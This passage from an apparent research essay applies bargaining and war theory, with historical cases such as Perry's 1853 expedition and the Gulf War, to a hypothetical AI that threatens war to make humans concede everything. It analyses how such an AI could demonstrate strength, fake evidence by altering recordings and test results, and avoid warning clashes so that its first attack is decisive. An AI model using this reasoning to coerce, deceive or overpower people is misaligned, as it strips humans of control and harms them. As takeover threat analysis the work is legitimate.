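Reclassifying the three as failures lowers the Cold War success rate to 27%, almost the same as the later rate. Sechser also rejects the logic, because few opponents would doubt a threat that was easy to carry out, and he mentions Amy Zegart's argument that drones make American threats more credible. He thinks the real problem is that visible efforts to avoid casualties show how much the United States dislikes losing soldiers. Similarly, if an AI went to great lengths to protect its data centres, people might think it depended on them.

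Sechser's criticism of the evidence is strong, though there are too few cases to settle the question. His point about force that requires little sacrifice doesn't apply while people still doubt the AI's strength, because an AI they could easily control could make the same threat.

Putting more resources into the threat would not necessarily make it more convincing. In the earlier example, humans would give 0.98 of the stake to an AI they believed was overwhelming but only 0.04 to one they thought they could control, so a controllable AI could gain 0.94 by passing for an overwhelming one. An overwhelming AI can already get 0.98 by fighting, so being believed is worth at most 0.02 to it, even if humans then surrender everything. If looking strong took the same resources for both, the controllable AI would be willing to give up far more. A convincing demonstration therefore has to be something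 a weaker AI could not do with any amount of resources it was willing to give up, just as a small army could not have shown Wilder 24,000 soldiers.

### Proof of ability and proof of intent

People who believe an AI would win may still doubt that it would treat them well after they surrendered. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a similar problem between states. They ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

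They see two main difficulties. First, even an aggressive country must stand to lose more by breaking its promise than it would gain by domination. Otherwise, it could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to dominate. Damage to its reputation may not be enough, because states usually punish broken promises in later dealings, and a dominant country might not need those dealings. Second, a country's intentions can change as leaders are replaced or as domination comes within reach.

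Patell and Guest think it is easier to reassure rivals who doubt that domination is possible. An AI that proved its strength would remove this doubt, and so could make its intentions harder to trust.

A show of strength could even cause a war if it frightens humans without fully convincing them that they would lose. Suppose the AI demands the whole stake, a war would do humans harm worth 0.3 of the stake, and they fear that surrender might bring the same harm. Before the demonstration, they think they have a 20% chance of winning and that surrender is 20% likely to be harmful. Surrender is then worth −0.06 to them and fighting −0.10, so they surrender. Afterwards, they put their chance of winning at 10%, but the display has also frightened them into thinking that surrender is 80% likely to be harmful. Surrender is now worth −0.24 and fighting −0.20, so they fight. If the demonstration had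 convinced them that their chance of winning was only 1%, they would still have surrendered.

Patell and Guest suggest making attacks on rivals difficult or impossible, so that the rivals don't have to rely on promises. An AI could do this by giving people lasting control over something it needed, such as its electricity supply. But it would then have more to lose in a war, so it would give up part of the advantage it had just demonstrated. Some people would also refuse to submit out of pride, even if the AI proved its strength and good intentions.

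### Whether humans could trust the evidence

When the Union colonel John Wilder was deciding whether to surrender at Munfordville in 1862, he could count the Confederate guns himself. Opponents are easier to fool when they see only what their enemy wants them to see. In 1940, the British placed fake tanks and artillery on the Italians' southern flank in Egypt and used anti-aircraft guns to keep reconnaissance planes away. The Italians prepared for an attack from the south, and the heavily outnumbered British attacked successfully in the northwest. People judging an AI's strength might likewise depend on recordings, test results and computer records that it could alter.

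A display of strength can be convincing even if some controllable AI systems could fake it, but how many could do so without making it unconvincing depends on what people already believe. In the earlier example, people who started out 60% sure that the AI was overwhelming would concede if fewer than about half of controllable systems could fake the display, while people who started out 10% sure would concede only if fewer than about 4% could.

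Some achievements are easy to check without trusting whoever produced them. For example, an AI could prove a difficult theorem in a form that a simple, independent program can verify. This would be good evidence of mathematical ability, but there is no obvious way to convert it into a chance of winning a war, as Goldstein argues about test scores. A better test of the AI's chance of winning would be a physical feat announced in advance, with observers at the scene, such as briefly cutting the power at many separate sites. But this could also show people which systems to repair.

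The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that advanced AI systems could disclose private information by letting others inspect copies of them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) models agents that can commit to disclosing what they know only if certain conditions are met, and finds circumstances in which this leads to efficient outcomes. Such methods seem better suited to bargaining between AI systems than with humans, because people would need to know that the copy was genuine and understand what they were inspecting. They could ask another AI to inspect it for them, but they would then have to trust that AI.

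Humans could also test their own defences without relying on anything the AI showed them. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to learn its own strength in secret, for instance through military exercises. A state that finds it is weaker than it thought may accept an offer it would otherwise have rejected. But in the model, the risk of war is highest when learning is moderately expensive, because the other side then can't tell whether the state has learned its strength and may make it an unacceptable offer. This would be less of a problem with an overwhelmingly strong AI, since it would demand nearly everything whether or not humans had tested their defences.

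### Two shows of force

Commodore Matthew Perry's expedition to Japan won concessions through a display of strength. In July 1853, Perry entered Edo Bay with four American warships, two of them steamships. He delivered a letter asking Japan to open relations with the United States and said he would return for an answer. He came back with a larger squadron in February 1854, and the next month Japan agreed to protect shipwrecked sailors and to let American ships take on supplies at two ports.

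Besides the evidence of Perry's ships, the Japanese government knew that Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War about a decade earlier. Perry asked for much less than everything at stake, and Japan had months to consider its answer. The government could have feared that more demands would follow, and in 1858 another treaty opened more ports and allowed trade.

The United States was just as open about its forces in the months before the Gulf War, but Iraq did not withdraw from Kuwait by the deadline of 15 January 1991. Lindsey points out that the *New York Times* published general troop numbers, and that Iraqi strategists never expected to defeat an American assault. They expected the United States to negotiate after suffering several thousand casualties. This expectation was reasonable, since American planners predicted 2,000 dead and 8,000 wounded in a direct assault on Kuwait.

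The Americans secretly planned to attack through the desert to the west, with only 3,000 to 5,000 expected casualties. The plan relied partly on satellite navigation, and most of the receivers were commercial models that Iraq could have bought and tested. The United States could easily have shown Iraq that the attack was possible, but Iraq would then have moved its defences.

In the model's terms, Iraq could see that p was high but thought c_A was also high. The American display failed to correct this because keeping c_A low depended on surprise. An AI that proved it would win might likewise fail to persuade people who thought it would lose too much in the process. The two cases also differ in many other ways, including what each side demanded and Saddam Hussein's fear of a revolt, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the demonstrations.

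### Learning by fighting

If no demonstration convinces people, a war might, because battles can bring the two sides' estimates of their relative strength together, as Blainey argued. Gibilisco and colleagues cite research by Tchaouchev (2025), which found that uncertainty about how well cannons worked increased conflict at first in the fifteenth century, but that later battles reduced it by aligning states' beliefs.

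People should be able to detect a very large capability gap quickly. Suppose an AI wins each small clash with the same probability that it would win the war, which is 0.99 if it is overwhelming and 0.05 if humans can control it. People who begin only 1% sure that it is overwhelming will be about 80% sure after losing two clashes, which is enough to make them concede. A small gap takes much longer to detect. To go from 50% to 95% sure that an opponent's chance of winning each clash is 0.55 rather than 0.45, people would need to see it win 15 more clashes than it lost, which would take around 150 clashes.

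Fey mentions an argument by Wittman (1979) that fighting may not bring two sides closer to agreement, because the side that does well in battle raises its demands while the other lowers its own. This argument is also weaker when the capability gap is very large, since an AI that already demands everything cannot raise its demands. According to Lindsey, another reason wars can continue is that new secret plans can appear during the fighting, even after both sides know each other's overall strength.

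All this suggests that lopsided wars should be short, but cases vary. The ground fighting in the Gulf War lasted about four days, while Finland held out for more than three months against a much larger Soviet Union. The length of a war also doesn't show why it ended. Iraq's army may have stopped fighting because its leaders had learned how strong the Americans were, or because it could no longer fight effectively. And a side that knows it is weaker can still prolong a war by avoiding open battle.

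Learning an AI's strength during a war helps only if people can still settle after losing the first clashes. An AI that wanted to surprise people would avoid small clashes, because these would warn them and let them prepare. If its first attack was decisive, people would learn its strength too late to negotiate.

Humans might learn more from someone else's defeat. Fey notes that European countries sent officers to observe the American Civil War, and that air battles over Lebanon in 1982 seemed to show how American and Soviet aircraft compared. If an AI overpowered a single company or country, the rest of humanity could learn from it in the same way, provided they found out what had happened and still had time to respond.
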